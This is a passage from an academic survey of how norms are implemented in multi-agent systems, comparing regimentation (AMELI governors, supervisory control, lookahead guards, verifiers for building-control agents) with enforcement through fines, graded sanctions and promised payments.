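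Under Galimullin and colleagues' rule, an agent whose only options are two forbidden actions keeps both. They mention that the designer could remove just one, but would then have to rank the actions to decide which. The rule keeps the system running but allows violations, since *P* ⊆ *C* fails if an agent can reach a state where it has only forbidden actions. Adding a loop at that state instead would preserve the norm, but the agent may remain stuck there.

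### AMELI's governors

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a platform of the same name that blocks forbidden actions in the same way as a loop. The platform runs electronic institutions, such as markets in which outside agents interact only by sending messages. Each activity follows a protocol, a transition system whose arrows are labelled with the messages that agents may send at each point.

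AMELI gives each outside agent a governor, a program that handles all its communication, so these agents cannot contact each other directly. When an agent tries to send a message, its governor passes the request to the scene manager, the program that runs the activity. The scene manager checks whether the message matches an arrow that leaves the protocol's current state and meets any conditions attached to that arrow. If so, the protocol moves to its next state and the governors of the addressees deliver the message. If not, the protocol stays in its current state, and the sender's governor informs the sender that the action failed and why. In one run of an auction, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejected the request because it broke a condition in the rules, so the bid never took place.

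This arrangement suits a designer who cannot change the agents' inner workings. An agent can be written in any programming language, as long as it can open a communication channel to its governor. AMELI reads the institution's rules from a separate file, so the designer can change the rules by loading a new file.

AMELI rejects any message that is not on its list of permitted messages, whereas the deletion formula starts with everything the agents can do and removes what is forbidden. The difference matters when the designer has overlooked a message, because AMELI blocks it whether it is harmful or harmless. Grossi and colleagues criticised AMELI in 2006 for requiring the designer to know every possible move in advance.

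Dastani, Grossi and colleagues write in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* that agents can never violate norms in AMELI, which is true of the rules about which messages an agent may send, but not of obligations. For example, a buyer whose offer succeeds may acquire an obligation to pay. The governor adds the obligation to a list, informs the buyer, and removes it from the list when the buyer pays. Esteva and colleagues describe nothing that would make the buyer pay. A filter cannot produce a message, so even if the governor blocked every other message until the payment arrived, the buyer could send nothing.

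### Checking the result instead of the action

AMELI checks a message before it takes effect. Whether other actions violate a norm depends on their results. For these, Grossi and colleagues propose a "retarded" (delayed) precondition. The agent may act, but the system undoes the action if its result is unacceptable.

To express this, they introduce a compound action φ | *a*, which means doing *a* with the result φ:

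- [φ | *a*]ψ is true at a state if every *a*-arrow from it that ends where φ is true also ends where ψ is true;
- ⟨φ | *a*⟩ψ is true at a state if some *a*-arrow from it ends where both φ and ψ are true.

Dynamic logic, a modal logic for reasoning about programs, can already express this. It has a symbol ; for "and then" and a test ?φ, which lets a program continue only if φ is true. The definition is then

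[φ | *a*]ψ = [*a*; ?φ]ψ

and both sides are equivalent to [*a*](φ → ψ). Similarly, ⟨φ | *a*⟩ψ is equivalent to ⟨*a*⟩(φ ∧ ψ).

The example is a tower of three blocks, with *a* on the floor, *b* on *a*, and *e* on *b*. The arm pulls out *a* and puts it on *c*. There are three possible results, and the designer accepts only the one in which the arm has slid *a* out so carefully that *e* still sits on *b*. If *T* stands for on(*a*, *d*) ∧ on(*e*, *b*) ∧ clear(*c*), the requirements are:

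| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *T* → ⟨on(*e*, *b*) \| move(*a*, *d*, *c*)⟩⊤ | The arm can move *a* in such a way that *e* stays on *b*. |
| *T* → [¬on(*e*, *b*) \| move(*a*, *d*, *c*)]⊥ | The arm cannot move *a* with any other result. |
| *T* → [on(*e*, *b*) \| move(*a*, *d*, *c*)]on(*a*, *c*) | If *e* stays on *b*, then *a* ends up on *c*. |

The formula in the middle row is false in the original model, where two of the three arrows lead to states in which *e* is no longer on *b*. It becomes true only after the designer removes those two arrows. The formulas therefore describe the system the designer wants, but not the transformation that produces it.

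### The die and the role of determinism

Grossi and colleagues illustrate the advantage of retarded preconditions with a norm against throwing a 6 with a die. If the system can undo a throw, it can let the player throw and cancel the result if it is a 6. Without retarded preconditions, they write, the only way to regiment the norm is to forbid throwing. That would also prevent the five permitted results.

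Their own deletion formula does not lead to this ban. In a transition system, six "throw" arrows leave the state in which the player holds the die, and only one of them ends in a violation. The formula deletes that arrow and keeps the other five. A total ban requires a cruder transformation:

*R*a″ = *R*a − {(*w*, *w*′) : *pre* is true at *w* and some *a*-arrow from *w* ends in a violation}

An ordinary ban deletes all of an action's arrows from a state if even one of them leads to a violation. When actions are deterministic, each state has at most one *a*-arrow, so banning and undoing differ only when an action has several possible results. But the models of Grossi and colleagues have to satisfy ⟨*a*⟩φ → [*a*]φ, which rules out such actions. They drop this condition in passing when they introduce retarded preconditions. Retarded preconditions keep no results that an ordinary ban would delete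 if the condition holds, and if it is dropped, the deletion formula already removes only the bad results.

The two methods differ in the work they require of the designer. The designer can remove all the "throw" arrows by taking away the die. To remove only the arrow that leads to a 6, the designer has to see how the die lands and be able to undo it, since the player controls whether to throw but not the result. The deletion formula does not account for this difference in difficulty.

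The model also omits what happens to the probability of the deleted result. If the player has to throw again after every 6, each of the other five numbers has a probability of 1/6 + (1/6)² + (1/6)³ + … = 1/5. If the player loses a turn instead, each of the five numbers keeps its probability of 1/6, and one turn in six, on average, produces no number. The same five arrows remain in both cases, although a bet on a 5 is more likely to win in the first.

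A system can sometimes work out the result of an action without carrying it out. Dastani and colleagues designed a programming language that does this. In their example, a passenger starts outside an underground station without a ticket. Being on the platform without a ticket is an ordinary violation with a fine of 10 euros, while being on the train without one has a special label, *viol*⊥. Before each action, the program computes the state that would result, works out which violations it contains, and allows the action only if *viol*⊥ is not among them. The passenger can therefore enter the platform without a ticket and pay the fine, but cannot board the train. Nothing has to be undone, because the program itself determines what each action does, whereas a system that depends on the roll of a real die has to wait for the die to land before it can check the result.

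### Results that cannot be undone

A system that undoes violations lets them happen first. A play in which the player throws a 6 passes through a state with a violation label, so strictly speaking the system fails *P* ⊆ *C*. It satisfies this condition only if the action, the check and the undoing count as one step that nobody can interrupt. This assumption is reasonable for one example in Grossi and colleagues, a database that accepts an update if no other update happened at the same time and otherwise rolls it back, because databases can hide an update from other users until they accept it. Their example from tax law is less convincing. A country checks after three years whether a person who left has really moved away, and if the person has come back, it retracts the consequences of leaving. By then, the person has made decisions for three years based on a tax status that turns out not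 to apply.

Some results cannot be undone. If the arm drops *e* and *e* breaks, putting it back on *b* does not restore the tower. Someone who has read a confidential file still knows its contents after the system closes it. To prevent such results, the designer has to ban every action that might produce them, as with the ban on throwing the die. The alternative is to let violations happen and punish them.

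Grossi and colleagues present Admiral Nelson as a major example of a retarded precondition. Nelson defied an order, defeated the Spanish fleet and became a hero, but would have faced a court martial if the attack had failed. Although the example shows people judging an action by its result, a court martial punishes the commander and cannot undo a defeat. The example is therefore a case of enforcement, in which the violation remains possible but has consequences.

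### Events that the designer cannot block

The deletion formula can remove any arrow, but in practice the designer cannot control some events. Engineers study this limit in the theory of supervisory control, where a controller called a supervisor restricts a system by disabling some of its events. In *Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Takai (2014) says the theory's unique feature is that it deals with uncontrollable events, which the supervisor cannot disable.

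In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham describe a machine that can be idle, working or down. An idle machine can start a job. It then either finishes and becomes idle again, or breaks down and needs repair. Suppose a norm forbids the machine to be down. The designer can't stop a working machine from breaking down, so the only way to guarantee compliance is never to let it start a job.

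The textbook chapter *Supervision of Discrete-Event Systems* bases the theory on controllable languages, where a language is a set of sequences of events. Suppose *K* is the set of sequences that the designer wants to permit, including the beginnings of every permitted sequence. *K* is controllable if, whenever an uncontrollable event can follow a sequence in *K*, the longer sequence is also in *K*. The set of sequences in which the machine works but never breaks down is not controllable, because a breakdown can follow any start. When a designer has to permit less than intended, the best choice is what Takai calls a maximally permissive supervisor, which forbids no more than necessary.

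The library has the same problem. It cannot stop a loan's due date from arriving, so it could make late returns impossible only by lending nothing.

In *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, Reniers and Cai (2024) let the supervisor also force certain events to happen, and a forced event can pre-empt an uncontrollable one. For example, if an e-book lending platform automatically ends each loan before the deadline passes, nobody can return an e-book late. Forcing can also bring about an action that a norm requires, which a filter like AMELI's governor cannot do.

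### Violations that become unavoidable

Even if the designer can block every event, blocking the last step before a violation may be too late. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, give an example with six states and two paths:

s0 → s1 → s2 → s3, where the system stays for ever

s0 → s4 → s5, where the system stays for ever

A norm requires a fact *p* to always be true, and *p* is false only at s3. The deletion formula removes the arrow from s2 to s3, which turns s2 into a dead end. To keep the system running, the designer has to block the step from s0 to s1, two steps earlier.

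Alechina and colleagues block steps with a guard, a function that takes the history of the system so far and returns the states it may enter next. A guard works while the system is running, whereas the deletion formula changes the model beforehand. The two differ little in a tree, because each state has only one history. In other transition systems a guard is more flexible, because it can allow a step after one history and block the same step after another.

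Guards also help with a norm that Grossi and colleagues mention, against taking any action three times in a row. A guard can block an action once the agent has taken it twice in a row. In a tree, the deletion formula has the same effect, because the state reached after two repetitions is different from the state reached after one. Grossi and colleagues argue that the designer needs a retarded precondition here, because regimentation would require predicting whether the agent will take the action three times and not two or four, but neither method needs this prediction.

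A guard's lookahead, the number of steps ahead that it checks, determines how early it can act. At s0, a guard with a lookahead of three detects s3 at the end of the first path and blocks s1. A guard with a lookahead of two detects only s1 and s2, where *p* is true, and lets the system enter s1. There the guard detects s3, but it has no acceptable step left. Alechina and colleagues prove that for some norms the lookahead has to be as long as the longest path in the model that does not repeat a state.

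An easier method works when the norm only concerns which states the system passes through. The designer lists the violation states, then keeps adding states whose arrows all lead to listed states until no more qualify. In the example, the list begins with s3 and then gains s2 and s1. State s0 stays off the list because it has an arrow to s4. A guard that keeps the system out of the listed states needs to check only one step ahead. If there are uncontrollable events, the list must also include any state from which such an event leads to a listed state. A later section covers automatic ways of finding restrictions like these.

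The list is unnecessary if every state has an arrow back to itself. Alechina and colleagues show that a guard for "*p* is always true" then needs to check only the next state, provided that the system starts where *p* is true. The system can always stay where it is instead of entering a state where *p* is false. In the example, however, it could go to s2 and wait there for ever, which complies with the norm but may defeat the purpose of the system.

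A norm that requires something to happen eventually is violated by waiting for ever. For example, a system may be able to stay in its first state or move to a second, where *p* is true, and the norm may require *p* to become true at some point. A guard can force the move immediately, but this rules out permitted behaviour such as waiting one step and then moving. If the guard always allows one more step of waiting, the system may wait for ever. Alechina and colleagues prove that no guard allows exactly the behaviour that complies with this norm. Adding a deadline solves the problem, because waiting past it is a violation that the guard can block.

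### Norms about physical conditions

Many norms concern physical conditions, which the designer can control only indirectly. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) discusses AI agents that run the heating, cooling and power supply of buildings. A rule may require every occupied room to stay at or below 28°C. The designer can block a command to the cooling system but cannot directly stop the temperature from rising. Regimentation therefore means blocking commands that a model of the building predicts will break the limit, and it is only as reliable as the prediction.

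Ghoroghi works through a hypothetical case. On a summer afternoon, an agent for the electricity grid offers to pay an office building to use 120 kilowatts less between 14:00 and 16:00. The agent that operates the building proposes to save 150 kilowatts by letting the cooling water get three degrees warmer. Every command has to pass a verifier, a program that predicts temperatures with a margin of error of 1.2 degrees at 95% confidence. The verifier predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5°C, or 28.7°C with the margin. That is above the limit, so it rejects the command and reports the reason. The operating agent then proposes to cool the building in advance and let the water get only two degrees warmer. The new prediction is 26.7°C, or 27.9°C with the margin, and the verifier accepts. The numbers are illustrative, and Ghoroghi notes that real margins for such predictions are often larger.

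A command that passes this test can still lead to a room at 29°C if the model is wrong or omits something that happens. Ghoroghi therefore requires sensors to keep checking the temperature after the command has gone through. Any breach triggers an investigation and may lead to compensation for the occupants. Mistaken refusals are harder to detect because nobody can measure what a refused command would have done. An agent that believes a refusal was wrong can appeal to human auditors, who can simulate the command again using a more detailed model and the actual weather.

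The loop is also a less reliable remedy for dead ends in physical systems, because a building keeps changing after the verifier refuses a command. The sun still heats it, and without cooling the rooms would pass 28°C. Ghoroghi requires the building to have a fallback schedule, certified in advance, that takes over after every refusal. Commands also share a safety margin. An accepted command that warms the building leaves less room for the next one, so agents have a reason to submit requests before others do, and the verifier needs a rule for dividing the margin.

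### Is a regimented norm still a norm?

In their 2006 paper, Grossi and colleagues report an objection to regimenting norms. If nothing can go wrong, it no longer makes sense to talk about norms, and a regimented norm is "just a fact" for the agent. An arm that cannot move *a* while *b* lies on it is not obeying a rule, because it cannot do otherwise.

The objection is right about the transformed model taken by itself. In the ordinary blocks world, for example, nothing shows whether the arm lacks the strength to lift a stack or a designer has forbidden it. But norm implementation concerns the relation between two models. The new model has the restriction because the arm could commit a violation in the original one. A designer can restore the arrow by repealing the norm, which would not work if the arrow were missing because of a physical limit.

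The norm can also remain visible in the running system. In the program by Dastani and colleagues, an underground passenger cannot board without a ticket because one line attaches the label *viol*⊥ to being on the train without a ticket. If the programmer replaces *viol*⊥ with the label for ordinary violations, the passenger can board without a ticket and pay the 10-euro fine. This edit changes the norm's implementation but not the standard of behaviour. In AMELI, an agent can discover the rule from its governor's explanation of why a message failed.

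A regimented norm also differs from a physical limit in that it still determines what counts as a violation after the barrier breaks. If a ticket gate jams open and a passenger walks through without paying, the passenger has broken the rule the gate enforced. If an arm thought too weak to lift two blocks turns out to be strong enough, it has only disproved a belief about its strength. However, regimentation gives agents no practice in complying. An arm that has learned to stack blocks only in the regimented version has no reason to leave *a* alone in a workshop where it can lift the whole stack.

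## Making violations unprofitable

Enforcement leaves a forbidden action available but makes it less profitable than compliance. A library, for example, fines readers for late books. Agents can still violate the norm, so enforcement works only if the designer sets the payoffs correctly.

### Perfect enforcement

Grossi and colleagues start with an ideal case that they call perfect enforcement, in which the payoffs change without fail and nobody has to act to change them. The states and arrows stay as they are, and so do all the labels except the payoffs. Let Max(*i*) be the highest payoff that agent *i* gets at any final state with the label *viol*(*i*). Unless every final state is a violation, the new payoffs must satisfy

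*i*'s payoff at some final state > Max(*i*)

A final state with a payoff above Max(*i*) cannot be a violation, so the condition means that *i*'s best outcome is compliant. Max(*i*) has to refer to the new payoffs, although the definition does not specify this. In the robot arm's original tree, the highest payoff from a violation is 1, and none of the payoffs that Grossi and colleagues propose for the new tree exceeds 1.

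They swap the arm's two payoffs. Moving *b* by itself ("+") now pays 1, and moving the whole stack ("−") pays 0. If *pre* stands for the arm's situation at w1, the new model satisfies

*pre* → [+]payoff(*i*, 1) ∧ [−]payoff(*i*, 0)

The swap combines a reward of 1 with a fine of 1, but a reward or a fine alone can also meet the condition. If the designer adds a reward *r* to "+" and takes a fine *f* from "−", the arm gets *r* for complying and 1 − *f* for violating, so it complies whenever *r* + *f* > 1.

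| Change | Payoff of "+" | Payoff of "−" | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | "−" |
| fine of 2 | 0 | −1 | "+" |
| reward of 2 | 2 | 1 | "+" |
| reward of 1 and fine of 1 | 1 | 0 | "+" |

Under the definition, the last three rows are equally good. A designer might still rank them differently, because a reward has to be paid every time the arm complies, but a fine that deters violations is never paid.

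Regimentation makes the violation impossible, whereas perfect enforcement only makes it irrational. The new tree therefore satisfies *E* ⊆ *C* but not *P* ⊆ *C*, and the arm complies only if the payoffs in the model are right.

Grossi and colleagues cite the programming language of Dastani and colleagues as an example of perfect enforcement. In that language, a sanction always follows a violation, provided that the program observes every action. But the sanction in the underground example is only a new fact, "fined10", and the program does not represent what it costs the passenger. A certain 10-euro fine will not deter someone for whom entering the platform without a ticket is worth 12 euros.

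### Games with several agents

The condition is sufficient for a single agent, because that agent controls the whole path through the tree and chooses the path to its best final state, which is a compliant one. With several agents, the condition is too weak because another agent may decide which part of the tree agent *i* ends up in.

Suppose agent *j* moves first and picks L or R, and *i* then complies or violates:

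| *j*'s move | *i*'s reply | Payoff to *i* | Payoff to *j* |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | comply | 3 | 0 |
| L | violate | 2 | 0 |
| R | comply | 0 | 1 |
| R | violate | 2 | 1 |

Max(*i*) is 2, and *i* gets 3 by complying after L, so the condition holds. But after R, *i* gets 2 by violating and 0 by complying, so *i* violates. Since *j* prefers R, every equilibrium of this game ends in a violation, and the game fails even the weakest of the three compliance criteria. Grossi and colleagues write that more players "would not be a problem", since the designer could then use subgame-perfect equilibrium. That concept correctly predicts that *i* will violate here, but the condition on the payoffs has to change.

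The remedy is to compare *i*'s options at each point where *i* chooses. In *Ruling the Blocks World*, the companion version of the 2009 paper, Grossi and colleagues already state the condition this way. They require that whenever an arrow leads from a state to a violation that gives *i* a payoff of *x*, another arrow from the same state leads to a compliant state that gives *i* more than *x*. The game above doesn't meet this condition after R. A fine of 3 for violating after R would fix this, since *i* would then get −1 by violating and 0 by complying.

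This version looks only one step ahead. That is enough if every violation ends the game, but in a longer tree the state just after a violation may have no payoff yet. The designer then has to work backwards from the end. Let *v*(*w*) be the payoff that *i* eventually gets if play starts at state *w* and follows a subgame-perfect equilibrium. At every state where it is *i*'s turn and *i* has both kinds of option, the condition is

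highest *v*(*w*′) among compliant steps > highest *v*(*w*′) among violating steps

where *w*′ is the state to which the step leads. An agent that reasons as the theory assumes then never chooses a violating step when it has a compliant one. If ties produce several equilibria, the condition has to hold in each of them.

Sometimes *i* has no compliant step. For example, if someone has glued *b* to *a*, the arm's only move is "−" and every final state is a violation. Neither version of the definition secures compliance in this case. The main definition imposes no condition, so any payoffs satisfy it. The companion version requires a compliant arrow, which changing the payoffs cannot create.

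A fine can still be useful when an agent cannot comply, if the agent's own earlier choice led to that situation. Suppose keeping a library book at home is worth 4 to a reader, and lending it to a friend who is going abroad until after the due date is worth 6. Once the reader has lent the book, they cannot return it on time. But a fine of more than 2 makes lending worth less than 4, so a reader who foresees the fine keeps the book at home. The designer in effect treats lending as a violation, because lending makes a late return unavoidable. If a thief takes the book, no fine on the reader can bring it back on time, and only a norm addressed to the thief could help.

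### The size of a fine

Perfect enforcement assumes that every violation leads to a sanction. If the system notices only some violations, the fine has to be larger. Let *g* be what an agent gains by violating a norm, *p* the probability of detection and *F* the fine. A violation is worth *g* − *pF* on average, and compliance is worth 0. An agent that cares only about its average payoff therefore complies if

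*F* > *g*/*p*

With a gain of 10 and a 20% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 50. A fine of exactly 50 would leave the agent indifferent, because it would lose 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average. The required fine rises steeply as detection becomes rarer:

| Chance of detection | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 20% | 50 |
| 5% | 200 |
| 1% | 1,000 |

The models of Grossi and colleagues contain no chance events, but the designer can use the average payoff, here 10 − 0.2*F*, as the payoff of the violating state.

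A smaller fine is enough if detection also deprives the agent of its gain, for example because a customs officer seizes smuggled goods. The agent then keeps the 10 only in the 80% of cases that go undetected, which is worth 8 on average, so a fine above 40 makes the violation unprofitable.

Mistaken fines have the opposite effect. Grossi and colleagues warn that a system should not sanction without reason, because its norms would lose their power to motivate, and the same arithmetic shows why. If the system fines compliant agents with probability *q*, compliance is worth −*qF* instead of 0, and the condition becomes

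(*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*

If *q* is 5%, the fine in the example must exceed 10/0.15, or about 67. If the system fines the innocent as often as the guilty, *p* − *q* is zero and no fine is large enough.

Fines are also limited by what an agent can lose. In an open system, an agent that can leave freely may risk no more than the deposit it paid on entry. If the deposit is 30 and a violation brings 10, violations are unprofitable only if more than one in three is detected, however large the official fine. If detection is less frequent, the designer has to improve it or require a larger deposit. Agents respond to the probability of detection they expect, so better detection that they don't know about won't deter them until they begin to notice the fines.

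### Leaving something to lose

A fine can be too small, but Grossi and colleagues object to making every fine as large as possible, because after a very high punishment nothing is left to prevent further violations. They add that researchers have rarely studied this assumption formally.

For example, suppose a library holds a deposit of 100 from each reader and can take no more. Returning a book late is worth 10 to a reader, and keeping it for good is worth another 30. The library detects both. Under the harsh scheme it takes the whole deposit for lateness, and under the graded scheme it takes 20 for lateness and 100 for keeping the book.

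| What the reader does | Harsh scheme | Graded scheme |
|---|---|---|
| returns the book on time | 0 | 0 |
| returns it late | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| keeps it | 40 − 100 = −60 | 40 − 100 = −60 |

Before the due date, both schemes give the reader a reason to return the book. After that date, a reader under the harsh scheme does better by keeping the book, since they lose the deposit either way. Under the graded scheme, the reader still saves 50 by returning it.

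Both schemes satisfy the condition with Max(*i*), because returning the book on time is the best outcome in each. A perfectly rational reader would never be late, so the flaw in the harsh scheme would never show, but actual readers are sometimes late because they fall ill or forget. Comparing the options at each decision point reveals the flaw, provided that a step counts as violating only if it adds a new violation. Otherwise a reader who is already late would have no compliant step to compare.

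In general, let *M* be the most that the library can take, *F* the fine for the lesser violation, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ the gains from the lesser violation and from going on to the graver one. The fine has to satisfy

*g*₁ < *F* < *M* − *g*₂

which here means a fine between 10 and 70. Poor detection narrows this range. If the library notices one case in five, and notices both violations in a case when it does, the fine for lateness must exceed 50 and the extra penalty for keeping the book must exceed 150. The deposit would then have to be above 200, and with a deposit of 100 the library could not deter both.

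Dastani and colleagues grade the penalties in this way when they first describe their station, where boarding a train without a ticket carries a higher fine than entering the platform without one. Another method is to attach a new duty to each violation. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a customer who has to pay an invoice within 7 days. A customer who misses this deadline has to pay 5% extra within 15 days, and one who also misses the second deadline has to pay 10% extra within a month. On an invoice of 1,000 euros, a customer who is already late still saves 50 euros by meeting the second deadline. After that month the rule provides no further incentive, so the designer needs another sanction for customers who miss the final deadline.

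### Sanctions as marks on states

So far a sanction has been a number subtracted from a payoff at the end of a tree. Many systems have no end, and their agents act at the same time. For these, Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Changing the Rules of the Game*, describe sanctioning norms on concurrent game models, simplifying a construction by Bulling and Dastani (2016), in *Norm-based mechanism design*. A sanctioning norm has three parts:

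(φ, 𝒜, 𝒮)

The norm applies in states where the condition φ is true. If the agents perform a joint action from the set 𝒜 in such a state, they incur the sanctions in the set 𝒮, which are facts such as "fine".

In the example, two agents each choose action *a* or *b*, and the system has two states, *s* and *t*. If the agents choose the same action, the system moves to the other state. If they choose different actions, it stays where it is. The designer wants to penalise failures to coordinate and adopts the norm

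(⊤, {*ab*, *ba*}, {fine})

where ⊤ means that the norm applies everywhere and *ab* means that agent 1 chooses *a* and agent 2 chooses *b*.

Simply labelling *s* with "fine" would not work, because the agents would incur the fine when the system starts in *s*, and again whenever they reach *s* by coordinating. The label has to depend on how they got there, and many paths lead to *s*. The designer therefore adds a copy of *s*, called *u*, and a copy of *t*, called *v*. The copies carry the same facts as the originals plus the mark "fine". The designer then redirects the penalised actions to the copies:

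| State | Marked "fine" | After *aa* or *bb* | After *ab* or *ba* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | no | *t* | *u* |
| *t* | no | *s* | *v* |
| *u* (copy of *s*) | yes | *t* | *u* |
| *v* (copy of *t*) | yes | *s* | *v* |

Coordinating in *u* leads to *t*, just as it does in *s*. The fine therefore leaves the agents' later options unchanged, and the mark disappears once they coordinate. Galimullin and colleagues write the construction as a sequence of small edits in a logic called LAMB, which a later section covers.

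In this example the penalised actions don't change the system's state, so the designer can copy the state from either before or after the action. When an action does change the state, the designer has to copy the state after it, because otherwise the sanction would also cancel the change.

Regimentation would achieve nothing here, because it would make *ab* and *ba* loop back to the current state, which they already do. Only a sanction can distinguish coordinating from failing to coordinate.

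The mark "fine" does not record which agent is to blame, and when agents fail to coordinate, there may be no single agent to blame. To fine only one agent, the designer needs a separate mark for each agent. The mark also does not record the number of failures. Agents who fail to coordinate five times in a row are in the same state *u* as agents who have failed once, so a penalty that rises with each failure requires further copies.

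A mark deters only agents who want to avoid it. Suppose both agents care only about avoiding the fine in the next state. Then *aa* and *bb* are equilibria, but *ab* and *ba* are not, because either agent could escape the fine by switching. The fine does not help the agents decide between *aa* and *bb*, however. If each chooses *a* or *b* with equal probability, they incur the fine half the time, and neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. If random choices are allowed, the norm therefore satisfies only the weakest compliance criterion.

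### Promises that cost nothing

A suitable promise can remove this ambiguity. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study an interested party that can influence a game only by promising the agents payments that depend on what they do. It cannot change the rules, forbid any strategy or fine anyone. They assume that it can observe the agents' actions and that the agents trust it to pay.

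This approach assumes only that agents avoid dominated strategies, which is a weaker assumption than that they play an equilibrium. A strategy dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case.

In their example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 from the fast provider if it is the only user and 4 from the slow one. Sharing a provider halves these payoffs. Each cell gives agent 1's payoff first:

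| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The interested party wants the agents to use different providers. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one:

| | Agent 2: fast | Agent 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1: slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

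Agent 1 is now better off with the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 is better off with the slow one whatever agent 1 does. They choose different providers, so the interested party does not have to make either of the promised payments.

The same device works for the two agents who have to coordinate on *a* or *b*. The designer promises each of them a large payment if it chooses *a* while the other chooses *b*. Choosing *a* is then better for each agent whatever the other does, so they coordinate on *a* and the designer again pays nothing.

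Monderer and Tennenholtz also calculate the lowest price of any given outcome. Let *z* be a combination of strategies, with *z*ᵢ for agent *i* and *z*₋ᵢ for the others, and let *U*ᵢ be *i*'s payoff. In a finite game in which every agent has at least two strategies, the price of *z* is

*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ maxₓ [*U*ᵢ(*x*, *z*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ)]

where *x* ranges over *i*'s strategies. Each term is the most that an agent could gain by deviating from *z* alone, and the interested party has to compensate every agent for that gain. In the example, getting both agents to use the fast provider costs 2, because each could gain 1 by switching to the slow one. Getting both to use the slow provider costs 8.

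An outcome is therefore free if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Under the weakest compliance criterion, compliance is only one equilibrium among several, but the designer can make it a firm prediction at no cost. If compliance is not an equilibrium, the designer has to keep paying for it. The robot arm gains 1 by moving the stack, so a designer who cannot fine it has to pay slightly more than 1 each time it complies. The promised payment must exceed 1 because the arm has no opponent, so the designer cannot make an additional payment depend on an opponent's moves.

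The formula applies to a single outcome. A norm usually permits many, and the designer wants the cheapest way to keep the agents within that set. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that deciding whether this is possible for a given price is NP-hard, even with two agents, so no known method solves all such problems in time polynomial in the size of the game. They also show that the designer cannot in general achieve a zero price without knowing the agents' preferences.

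### Searching for norms and sanctions

A designer who can set every payoff in a finite tree can easily make violations unprofitable by giving agent *i* a payoff of 1 for each outcome in which it complies and 0 for each outcome in which it violates the norm. Agent *i* then has a reason to avoid a first violation wherever it still can. The problem becomes difficult when the designer has less control or knows less about the agents.

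Bulling and Dastani consider a designer who knows only that the agents' preferences belong to a given set. They worked out the main results in an earlier paper, *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2011). An agent's preferences are a list of statements about the future, each with a number attached, and the agent's payoff is the number beside the first statement that comes true. The statements are in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express that something happens eventually, always or until something else happens.

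A norm set contains rules that define violations, such as "parking without paying counts as a parking violation", and rules that attach sanctions to them, such as a fine of 50 euros. The designer also specifies which behaviour is desirable for each possible combination of the agents' preferences. A norm set implements this specification in Nash equilibrium if the criterion *E* ⊆ *C* holds for every such combination, meaning that every Nash equilibrium leads to the desired behaviour. This partly answers the objection that designers of open systems do not know the agents' payoffs.

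However, a norm set can satisfy this definition by eliminating all equilibria. Games with simultaneous moves may have no equilibrium unless agents can choose at random, and Bulling and Dastani's agents cannot. If there is no equilibrium, it is trivially true that every equilibrium leads to the desired behaviour, even though nobody can predict what the agents will do.

In Bulling and Dastani's example, two agents each show heads or tails on a coin. Both prefer a mismatch, but the designer wants the coins to match. Under the norm set, a mismatch is a violation, and the sanction deletes one of the facts true after it. The mismatched actions then no longer lead to any state in the model, so the agents cannot carry them out. A combination of strategies that includes these actions has a payoff of −1, and the only equilibria left are those in which the coins match. The rules have the form of a sanction,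 but their effect is closer to regimentation.

Bulling and Dastani acknowledge that their norm sets are very powerful. A sanction can change any fact that an agent cares about, so the designer can steer agents almost at will. Real authorities have less control. For example, a parking authority can fine a driver but cannot decide the result of a football match the driver cares about. Bulling and Dastani suggest limiting which facts a sanction can change, which would also let the model represent agents who are indifferent to every available sanction.

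They prove two results about how hard the designer's task is when agents choose actions based only on the current state. A given norm set works if, for every combination of strategies, either the behaviour is as desired or there is an agent who would gain by deviating. Checking this is Π₂ᴾ-complete, which places it among the hardest problems of the form "for every … there is …". Deciding whether any suitable norm set exists puts another "there is" in front and is Σ₃ᴾ-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. These are worst-case results, and a particular system may be much easier to analyse.

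### Agents who put their goals first

The arithmetic of fines assumes that a large enough fine outweighs any gain. Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2023), in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, drop this assumption. Their agents have a goal, expressed in LTL, and care about costs only as a secondary matter. Play goes on for ever, and an agent's cost is its average over all rounds. If *c* is the highest cost that an agent could incur in a round, its payoff is

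1 + *c* − cost, if it achieves its goal,

−cost, if it does not.

An agent's payoff is at least 1 if it achieves its goal and at most 0 if it doesn't, so no tax can induce it to give up that goal. A designer can influence only how the agent achieves it. In one example, two robots in a grid world have the goal of never crashing into each other. This leaves them free to do almost anything else, and the designer uses taxes to get them to pick apples and deliver them to a basket.

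Hyland and colleagues distinguish two tasks. E-Nash implementation means finding taxes under which at least one equilibrium satisfies the designer's objective, which corresponds to *E* ∩ *C* ≠ ∅. A-Nash implementation means finding taxes under which at least one equilibrium exists and every equilibrium satisfies the objective. This corresponds to *E* ⊆ *C* with the added requirement that *E* be non-empty, which Bulling and Dastani's definition lacks.

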